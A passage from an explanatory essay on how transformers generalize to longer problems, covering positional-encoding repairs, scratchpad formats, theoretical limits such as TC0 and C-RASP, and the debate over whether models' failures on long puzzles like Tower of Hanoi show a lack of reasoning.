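Another approach ensures that no position number is new at test time. In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023), the model trains on short inputs whose tokens get random position numbers from a much larger range, always in increasing order. Three tokens might be numbered 8, 31 and 200 instead of 1, 2 and 3. On one task, a model trained this way on sequences of up to 40 tokens reached strong accuracy on lengths from 41 to 500. It reached that accuracy much sooner than an ordinary model trained on sequences of up to 500, because short sequences take far less computation.

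McLeish, Bansal and colleagues also improved addition by changing how the model represents position, in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024).

### From 40 digits to 100, in some runs

Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, combined several of these repairs. They trained a transformer with 25 million parameters on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits, with reversed digits and index hints. The hints in each sum were consecutive symbols from a list of 102, starting at a random point, so even short sums gave the model practice with every label. (Qian and colleagues' labels may not have done this, if they always started from A.)

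The model used randomized positions and an encoding called FIRE. For a token at position i that attends to one at position j, FIRE adjusts the attention by

b(i, j) = f(ψ(i − j) / ψ(max{L, i})), with ψ(x) = log(cx + 1).

Here f is a small learned network, and c and L are learned numbers. The fraction compares the distance between the tokens with the current position, so it always lies between 0 and 1. Longer inputs therefore never give f a value outside the range that short inputs can produce.

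In the best of ten runs, the model solved more than 98% of 100-digit sums. With the other encodings tested, and with no encoding, accuracy fell visibly beyond 60 digits even in the best runs. This conflicts with Kazemnejad and colleagues' finding that leaving out the encoding works best, but the two studies used different data formats and compared different sets of encodings.

Without index hints, every encoding failed beyond the training lengths. The models again had more trouble finding the right digits than adding them. When models trained on 10 digits got 11-digit sums wrong, they had often added digits next to the correct ones. Carries did not seem to be the problem, since errors were about equally common with and without them.

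The ten runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. All of them reached almost zero training loss and were perfect on new sums of up to 40 digits, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely between runs and rose and fell during training. In a further test with three sets of starting weights and five data orders, the order also made a large difference, although some starting weights did well with almost any order.

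Anil and colleagues had seen a similar spread between models trained with different settings, but here the spread came from chance alone. The best of ten runs is therefore a poor guide to what training usually produces.

The mistakes suggest that many of the imperfect runs had learned something close to the general procedure. Excluding two runs that scored near zero, more than 90% of the wrong answers to 100-digit sums had just one wrong digit. A model that had lost its place in the numbers would probably have got many digits wrong.

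### Hiding the steps already used

Abbe and colleagues' repair changes which text the model can attend to as it writes. In the loop task, the ordinary scratchpad leaves the whole walk visible, so by the seventh step the text is longer than any in the training data. Their inductive scratchpad separates the steps with a marker and hides all but the latest one. It also renumbers the positions so that every step appears to come directly after the question, and the model therefore writes the twelfth step under the same conditions as the second.

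Formally, the model learns a function g that produces each state from the question Q and the previous state:

s[k] = g(Q, s[k − 1]).

The same equation describes the ordinary scratchpad if the model uses it as intended. The difference is that with an inductive scratchpad the model cannot use anything else. Abbe and colleagues report these results:

| Task | Longest in training | Generalized to |
|---|---|---|
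| Walking around a loop | 6 steps | 12 steps |
| Parity | 30 bits | 50 to 55 bits, depending on the run |
| Addition, with random gaps between digits | 10 digits | 18 digits |
| Addition, shifting the numbers at each step | 4 digits | 26 digits |

The increase from 4 digits to 26 is more than sixfold, but that method requires adding random tokens to the input, which makes it less natural. The approach also requires someone to decide what belongs in the state. For parity, the state needs only the running answer, but for long multiplication it would have to include every finished row. The model would then have to copy a longer and longer text from one state to the next, which is hard for transformers.

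### A limit on chains of thought

Kraus and colleagues prove a limit on which procedures repairs like these can extend to longer problems, if the format uses a fixed set of symbols. The limit involves TC<sup>0</sup>, a class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, however long the input. The circuits use "and", "or" and "not" gates, plus gates that switch on when a weighted sum of their inputs passes a threshold. The number of gates may grow with the input, but no faster than some fixed power of its length.

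Parity and addition are both in TC<sup>0</sup>. Theorists believe, but have not proved, that some other problems are outside it, such as working out whether a deeply nested formula of "and", "or" and "not" is true, or keeping track of five objects through a long series of swaps.

A transformer that answers directly can't solve problems outside TC<sup>0</sup>. Many researchers have argued that chain of thought succeeds because it lifts this limit, since every written token adds another pass through the layers. Kraus and colleagues show that the limit returns if the chain of thought also has to generalize to every length, at least with standard position encodings and a finite set of symbols.

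Their proof uses C-RASP, a relative of RASP-L in which a program gets its information mainly by counting earlier tokens of various kinds. Suppose a program makes three counts on a string of 100 bits. Each count is between 0 and 100, so there are about a million possible combinations, far fewer than the roughly 10<sup>30</sup> possible strings. Those counts determine everything the program writes afterwards. A TC<sup>0</sup> circuit could therefore make the counts and look up the final answer in a table, without working through the chain of thought, however long it is.

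The theorem applies to an idealized learner that always picks the simplest suitable transformer that fits its data. On any problem outside TC<sup>0</sup>, this learner must fail for some way of increasing the test length along with the training length. This doesn't imply that a model trained on 30 steps will fail at 60. Parity and addition are inside TC<sup>0</sup>, so the limit can't explain why models failed on them in 2022.

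When a chain of thought does generalize, the theorem guarantees that the learner gets it right beyond some training length, but it does not specify that length. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) argues for guarantees that do, because the scaling laws that predict a model's loss do not predict length generalization.

### Names for every place and a log of changes

To get past the limit, Kraus and colleagues looked for a way to simulate a Turing machine, which reads and rewrites symbols in a row of cells. A model could write out the whole row after every step, but it would have to copy a long string with repeated symbols each time. It could instead write only the changed cell, but to read a cell later, it would have to find the last entry for that cell among perhaps dozens of earlier ones. According to the theory they use, neither method generalizes reliably.

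Their solution has two parts. Each cell gets its own name, which they call a signpost token, so the model can find entries for that cell by matching the name. Longer inputs have more cells, so the vocabulary has to grow with the problem. The model also records each change with both the old value and the new one. Suppose cell c4 starts at 0 and the text contains these entries:

`c4: 0→1`, `c4: 1→0`, `c4: 0→1`

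For each symbol, the model starts with 1 if the cell originally held it and 0 if not, adds the number of changes to that symbol, and subtracts the number of changes away from it. For the symbol 1 this gives 0 + 2 − 1 = 1, and for the symbol 0 it gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The cell currently holds the symbol whose total is 1. The order of the entries doesn't affect the counts, so the model doesn't need to identify which entry came last.

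With this format and an unlimited supply of names, Kraus and colleagues prove that the idealized learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine at every length. The simulation takes four tokens per step for a machine with one row of cells. The earlier limit no longer applies because the model can now count the entries for whichever name it is processing, so a fixed number of counts doesn't summarize the input. Real models have finite vocabularies, but a model with room for N tokens needs only N/2 names, because each symbol and its name take up two tokens.

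They also trained real transformers with 25 million parameters on problems of length up to 30 and tested them up to 60. For parity, the steps only had to record changes, without names. For the bits 0 0 1 0 1 0 0, the ordinary steps are E E O O E E E, which show whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. The new format is E O E, which starts with E and adds a letter only when the answer changes. A model can produce this by alternating the letters until it has written one more letter than there are ones in the input, so it only has to compare two counts and never has to find the next bit. Models trained on the ordinary steps failed on longer strings, while those trained on the new format did well up to twice the training length.

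Names helped on tasks thought to be outside TC<sup>0</sup>. With them, models tracked five objects through about 1.7 times as many swaps as in training, and recording changes improved this further. Names also clearly improved results on nested formulas, but there the labels supplied part of the solution. They numbered the parts of each formula in order of evaluation and indicated which parts each operator combines.

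These results come from the best three runs for each format, which the researchers chose using problems longer than those in training. The results show what the formats make possible, but not how often training would succeed.

The formats also helped pretrained models without further training. Kraus and colleagues tested three openly available models, ranging from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, using prompts that contained five solved examples. Numbering the parts of a problem generally raised accuracy on formulas and swaps, especially on longer problems.

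### Predictions and results

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared the predictions of seven theories, including TC<sup>0</sup> and C-RASP, with the performance of small transformers that answer directly. For the length tests, they trained the models on inputs of 8 to 32 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 256. They ran each combination of three model sizes and nine ways of handling position five times. A task counted as solved if at least one of these 135 runs scored above 90%, adjusted for guessing, at every length.

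Predictions based on C-RASP were the most accurate, with 13 of 16 correct. That is only three more than predicting failure every time would have got right, because the transformers failed on 10 of the 16 tasks. Predictions based on TC<sup>0</sup> were correct for only 8. TC<sup>0</sup> sets an upper limit on what a transformer can compute, and many tasks below that limit are still too hard to learn.

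Two of C-RASP's three wrong predictions were that transformers would succeed on tasks with brackets nested to a limited depth. The third was that they would fail at 1-hop induction, in which the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and gives the symbol that followed it. C-RASP can't express this task because its counts can't depend on a comparison between two tokens. Yet transformers learned it with 5 of the 27 combinations of size and encoding, and extended it to eight times the length of the longest training input.

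This matters for Kraus and colleagues' account of the obstacles because the usual version of the task requires the model to use the latest earlier occurrence. Under their theory, that kind of search should not generalize, yet some transformers can evidently do it over a useful range. The TC<sup>0</sup> limit is better supported, since they also prove it for a broader idealization of transformers that doesn't rely on C-RASP.

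C-RASP can't express parity, so it correctly predicts that transformers will fail on it. But Altabaa and colleagues' transformers seem to have failed because training didn't find a solution, even for short strings. There are only 256 strings of eight bits, few enough to memorize, but after training on 65,536 examples the models got just 50% to 59% of their training examples right. Transformers trained on ordinary binary addition, without index hints or reversed digits, also failed on longer inputs, and their accuracy varied a great deal between runs even at the training lengths.

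None of the seven theories covers written steps, so the comparison does not test the theorem about chains of thought. But Altabaa and colleagues also tested language models with and without written reasoning, on inputs of up to 128 symbols. Without it, the five models did well throughout on only two kinds of task, both of which involve checking whether a single item is present. With it, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to the full length, though not binary addition. GPT-5's training data are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can say which of those lengths they included.

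## What failure on longer problems shows about reasoning

Many researchers have taken failures on longer problems as evidence that language models do not really reason. The argument has four steps:

1. A general procedure gives the right answer at every length.
2. A model that had learned the procedure would therefore solve longer problems.
3. These models fail on longer problems.
4. So they had learned surface patterns instead.

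Zhou, Nova and colleagues come close to stating the first two. They use "algorithmic reasoning" to mean learning the algorithm behind a task, and they write that algorithms are "immune to OOD performance degradation when executed properly", where OOD means out-of-distribution. They therefore treat success on longer problems as a good indication that a model has learned the algorithm. But a model that has learned a procedure might still fail on longer problems because it executes the procedure badly, not because it relies on surface patterns.

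### Knowing a procedure and carrying it out

People who know how to add still make mistakes in long sums. If someone got a 100-digit sum wrong, we would check their working before concluding that they had never learned addition. Most of the columns would probably be right, and the person could explain the carry rule and correct the mistake once somebody pointed it out.

Dziri and colleagues note that people can multiply three-digit numbers after learning the basic rules, whereas GPT-4 often got such problems wrong. That comparison is fair for short problems. But Dziri and colleagues also say they are testing for "full mastery", by which they mean 100% accuracy both inside and outside the training range, and no person working by hand would meet that standard on large enough numbers.

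Some models' errors were more like a person's than others. A person who adds short numbers perfectly doesn't start getting the first column wrong when the numbers have more columns. The parity models that Anil and colleagues fine-tuned made roughly that kind of mistake on long strings. The model they fine-tuned with solved examples in its input had a steady error rate, which made it much more like a careful person who occasionally slips.

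A model can also fail because a solution is too long for its context. This happened with some solutions when Zhou, Nova and colleagues had Codex add several numbers together. They wanted to know whether the model could follow the algorithm, so in their main comparison they counted only the problems whose solutions fitted. If they had scored the unfinished solutions as wrong, they would have mixed cases where the model ran out of context with cases where it failed to follow the algorithm.

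One unreliable operation can spoil an otherwise sound procedure. In the same researchers' tests of two-number addition, Codex never added a column wrongly but sometimes miscopied the digits it still had to add. Copying is part of the procedure, so a model that copies unreliably does not seem to have fully learned to add. But its copying errors don't show that its other operations relied on surface patterns.

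People also catch some of their own mistakes, and newer models do this more than older ones. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares thinking models with ordinary models trained to follow instructions. On tests that reward step-by-step computation, the thinking models recovered from a detected failure two to three times as often, but on one of those tests, a set of visual puzzles, they still recovered only 23% of the time. On a logic test that mostly rewards recognizing patterns, the ordinary models recovered more often. Self-correction therefore reduces the damage from slips, but many remain uncorrected.

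### Rules that hold over a limited range

The first step of the argument holds for a procedure that works at any length, but a rule can be sound without being that general. A computer's circuit for adding whole numbers handles a fixed number of binary digits, often 64. It combines digits and carries correctly in every column it has, without memorizing answers or matching surface patterns, but it fails on longer numbers because it has no more columns.

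Qian and colleagues trained a T5 model to add using column labels, and it stopped after five columns of a six-digit sum. It may have learned a proper method of addition that works on exactly five columns, or it may have learned something cruder. Its failure on longer sums is consistent with both.

Tests at familiar lengths are better than tests at new lengths for distinguishing a limited rule from a surface pattern. An adding circuit works equally well on every pair of numbers that fits. But Liu and colleagues' transformers failed to compute parity for strings of the usual 100 bits when the number of ones was unusual, and GPT-J multiplied rare numbers far less accurately than common ones. Such gaps are hard to explain if a model runs one rule on every input, unless the rare cases are harder for some other reason.

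Even when a model clearly lacks the general procedure, "surface pattern" may be a poor description of what it learned. Anil and colleagues attribute the failures of fine-tuned models to a tendency to pick up "non-sequential" patterns that don't apply to longer problems. For parity, that pattern was counting the ones. Counting is a valid way to find parity, and a person might well use it, but these models could handle only the totals they had seen in training. "Non-sequential" describes how the model organizes its work, so we can infer little from the term about how superficial that work is.

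Dziri and colleagues found that correct answers were associated with familiar sub-computations, and concluded that "pattern matching—and not general reasoning capabilities—may be the cause" of those answers. Their introduction makes the stronger claim that models mostly rely on "shallow, rote learning". But their limitations section acknowledges that they had no access to the models' activations, so for scratchpads they could establish only a correlation between what a model writes and the text before it. Their evidence supports the cautious conclusion better than the claim in the introduction.

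Wei and colleagues take no side, and leave it "as an open question" whether a model that writes a chain of thought is reasoning.

### When a model succeeds

Success on longer problems is not necessarily proof of reasoning. One doubt, which Wei and colleagues raise about their own puzzles, is that the model may only be copying the form of its examples. They write that when a coin or last-letter puzzle is as short as the examples, "perfect solution structures are already provided", and the model only has to repeat the same steps with new names. Small models failed even at that, so filling in a known structure was not trivial for them.

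On longer puzzles, the model also has to extend the structure, which Anil and colleagues call template matching. The remaining work, "inferring the right state transitions", is nearly the whole task in their own framework, although they treat it as simply filling in the template. They define a problem as a starting state and a series of changes to it, and its length as the number of changes. They suggest that this definition covers tasks from running programs to summarizing novels.

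But success on longer problems can mislead for other reasons. A program may have handled most of the task, as with Qian and colleagues' cursor, or the pretraining data may have included equally long problems.

Even if a model solved problems of every length without shortcuts, that would be limited evidence that it reasons. A few lines of ordinary code can find the parity of any string that fits in memory, but hardly anyone would say that the code reasons. The programmer decided to compute parity and to do it by reading the string from left to right. If reasoning includes choosing a method, tests of column addition and coin flips leave out much of it, because the method is fixed before the model starts.

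### Separating the claims

Much of the disagreement comes from using one phrase, "genuine algorithmic reasoning", for at least three claims: that each written step follows from the steps before it, that the model applies the same rule at every length, and that the model inferred the rule rather than being given it in the prompt. Different experiments test each claim, and one can be true of a model when another is false.

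| Claim | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steps follow from earlier ones | Word problems, LaMDA 137B (Wei and colleagues) | 48 of 50 right answers had correct steps |
| Steps follow from earlier ones | Four-digit by two-digit multiplication (Dziri and colleagues) | 82.3% of right answers came after an error in the working |
| Same rule at every length | Parity after ordinary fine-tuning (Anil and colleagues) | Early steps went wrong on long strings |
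| Same rule at every length | Addition by Codex (Zhou, Nova and colleagues) | Column sums stayed correct, but copying did not |
| Model inferred the rule | Counting, learned from examples (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues) | Training up to 50 numbers extended to 100 |
| Model inferred the rule | Addition by Codex (Zhou, Nova and colleagues) | The prompt supplied the rule |

Wei and colleagues read by hand the steps LaMDA 137B wrote for 50 word problems it answered correctly and 50 it answered wrongly. Two of the correct answers had faulty steps and were right by coincidence. In 46% of the wrong answers, the steps were almost right, with one slip such as a miscalculation or a missing step. In the rest, the steps showed a serious misunderstanding of the problem or were incoherent. So nearly half of the failures resemble a person's slips, while the others look like a failure to reason about the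 problem at all.

A written step can follow logically from the one before even if the model did not use the earlier step to produce it. For example, a model may recount the ones for each line of a parity scratchpad instead of updating the result from the previous line. Wei and colleagues describe a chain of thought as an "interpretable window" into a model's behaviour, but add that fully characterizing the computations behind an answer remains an open question. Whether the written steps reflect those computations is a separate question from whether the model can solve longer problems.

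The claim about inferring the rule is the hardest to test in a pretrained model. Zhou, Nova and colleagues gave Codex the rule in the prompt, and say their results with corrupted examples suggest that it was "following the algorithm as it is specified in-context". They compare their method to the way children learn arithmetic at school. The comparison is helpful because a child who applies a teacher's rule to new sums is doing arithmetic, even though the child didn't discover the rule. The argument from length is only about how well a model carries out a rule on longer problems, not whether it learned the rule by inferring it.

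Those experiments suggest that Codex did a little more than copy. The multiplication prompt explained in words how to split a long number into groups of at most three digits, but its worked examples never split a number more than once. When a number needed several splits, Codex made them correctly, which required working out how the general method applied to a case that no example showed.

One prompt gave Codex four examples of subtraction and two of addition. Codex usually picked the right method for each question, although the steps differ. When the researchers removed the two addition examples, Codex got much worse at subtraction. Replacing them with two more subtraction examples restored its original performance. So the addition examples had helped with subtraction about as much as extra subtraction examples would have. A model that only copied the closest example would gain little from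 examples of a different operation, so Codex was probably drawing on what the two procedures have in common.

### Four puzzles of growing size

Researchers at Apple revived the argument from length in June 2025, when reasoning models had replaced the prompted models of 2022. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested several reasoning models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on puzzles that could be enlarged one piece at a time. They chose puzzles over standard mathematics tests because models may have seen the answers to those tests in training.

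| Puzzle | Task | Length of the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks of different sizes from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 moves, so 31 for 5 disks and 255 for 8 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding and jumping forwards | (N + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1 moves, so 24 for N = 4 |
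| River Crossing | Take N actors and their N agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 crossings for N = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack | Depends on the arrangement |

The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked every move. The ordinary models did at least as well as the thinking models on the smallest puzzles, but the thinking models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, all of them scored close to zero.

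The amount of written thinking also grew with puzzle size at first, then unexpectedly shrank as the puzzles approached the size at which the model's accuracy collapsed, although it had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini. On small puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early and went on to try wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it tended to find the right solution late, and on large ones it often stuck with an early wrong attempt. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that these models still "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities", which is close to the last step of the old argument.

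We can learn little from a score of zero on a 255-move puzzle, since one bad move is enough to cause it. The position of the first bad move is more informative. Claude was nearly perfect on five disks, which take 31 moves. With eight disks, the models' first mistake typically came at around the 40th move. If the error rate per move were the same for both puzzles, roughly half of the 31-move solutions would also have contained a mistake, so the error rate must have risen with the number of disks.

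In the shortest solution to the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, the first 31 moves solve the five-disk puzzle by moving the five smallest disks to another peg. If the models kept to that solution, they usually completed the part they could have solved separately and made a mistake soon afterwards. But Claude made more than 100 correct moves before its first mistake with ten disks, and fewer than 50 with twelve. These results count against the claim that the models applied one rule equally well at every size, and they don't depend on how long the full solution was.

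*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of a failed solution. Qwen3-4B, a small model answering without extended thinking, had to solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with seven disks, which takes 127 moves. Its first 22 moves were correct, but at the 23rd it put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. It continued to move 63 and then declared that all the disks had arrived, which did not follow from the moves it had written. A six-disk puzzle takes 63 moves, so the model may have been following the outline of a solution to that smaller puzzle, although one example can't establish that.

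### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

The best-known reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days and argues that the collapse came mostly from the design of the experiments. The comment credits Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, with most of the writing. The dispute centred on two of the four puzzles, Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, which *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) calls the most discussed and revealing.

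Lawsen's clearest criticism concerns River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues originally included puzzles with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three. Those puzzles have no solution, so no model could have scored above zero on them. Lawsen also says that models lost marks for correctly recognizing this, but gives no example. Shojaee and colleagues left these puzzles out of a later version of their paper. They describe the problem as a change in the puzzle's structure, since six pairs need a boat that holds four, and point out that most models had already collapsed at three pairs. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 crossings, so removing the unsolvable ones does not change the main result.

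The criticism about output limits is weaker. Lawsen estimates that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens. An eight-disk solution would take about 2,550 tokens, and a model with a 64,000-token limit could write out the solution for twelve disks. An earlier version of the comment assumed that the models wrote out the whole list of moves again at every step of their reasoning. That put the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed. Readers pointed out that models don't work that way, and the corrected estimate no longer matches the point of failure.

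Lawsen therefore argues that models *choose* to stop before they reach the limit, and quotes one that broke off a Tower of Hanoi solution "to avoid making this too long". Some models evidently do this, which might explain why written thinking shrinks on large puzzles. But a list of moves that stops early should be correct up to that point, so it is hard to see how keeping the answer short would lead a model to make an illegal move 40 moves into an eight-disk puzzle.

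Other critics blamed the randomness in how models choose each token, which gives a long answer many chances to go wrong. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by running DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most likely token, and its accuracy still collapsed on longer problems. This shows that random sampling was not the main cause. But a model's most likely token can also be wrong, so the test doesn't rule out ordinary slips.

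In the same test, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at 4 blocks in Blocks World with the temperature at zero, but not until 30 blocks with normal random sampling. This counts against the idea of a fixed limit on reasoning, because the temperature doesn't change anything the model has learned. If it can move the point of collapse that far, that point is a poor measure of whether the model knows a general method.

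Lawsen also notes that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, although the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding a valid solution is easy, but finding the shortest becomes very hard as the number of blocks grows. A model that followed the prompt may therefore have attempted a much harder task than the one the researchers scored.

### Writing the program and making the moves

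In one test, Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, rather than for the solution itself. They did this with "very high accuracy", in fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact scores and says there was no budget for enough trials to be statistically reliable.

Such a program is a general procedure because it works for any number of disks. But it also appears in many textbooks, so a model could reproduce it from memory. Shojaee and colleagues give a similar reason for not letting models use tools. They compare the restriction to making students integrate by hand in an exam. The teacher already has the answer and wants to find out whether the students understand the method.

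The researchers also tried giving the models the algorithm. When the prompt included the steps for Tower of Hanoi, a model only had to carry them out, yet accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. The same happened with Checker Jumping, which they chose because models were less likely to know its solution. They found this surprising, since carrying out a method should take much less work than finding one.

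The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi is less surprising given the results from 2022, when Codex needed the rule and the remaining digits in every step, not just a statement of the method. The Tower of Hanoi prompt asked only for a list of moves, each with a disk and two pegs, which doesn't record where the other disks are. A model could keep that record in its thinking, but Lawsen reports that on large puzzles models tend to go straight to the final list. They then have to work out the state of the pegs from all the moves so far, which scratchpads were meant to make unnecessary. Having the model write the contents of each peg after every move would show how much of the collapse comes from losing track of the disks.

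Lawsen's test suggests that the models could state a rule that works for any number of disks, while the original experiments show that they could not reliably carry it out for a few hundred moves. These results are compatible because the tests measured different abilities. A person who could write the program would probably also make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves if they had to call out the moves without looking at the disks.

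In River Crossing, by contrast, the models failed on a short solution. Claude solved 31-move Tower of Hanoi puzzles almost perfectly but could not solve the 11-crossing puzzle for three pairs, typically breaking a rule by about the fourth or fifth move. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models have rarely seen larger River Crossing puzzles in training because examples are scarce on the web. This would support the view that the models depend on familiar solutions. Another possible cause is that Tower of Hanoi has a simple rule for choosing each move, while River Crossing requires a search among several boatloads, most of which fail. GPT-3 had the same difficulty with deductions that offered more than one valid next step. The researchers reply that the search for 11 crossings is still small, but neither explanation has been tested directly, for example with an unfamiliar puzzle that has a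 simple rule for every move.

The models in the study date from early 2025, and later ones can carry out far more steps. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, GPT-5 usually completed more additions than the 2,047 moves needed to solve the puzzle with eleven disks. Keeping one total is easier than tracking eleven disks, so GPT-5 might still fail the puzzle. But the collapse after one or two hundred moves evidently doesn't show a limit on how many simple steps language models in general can carry out.
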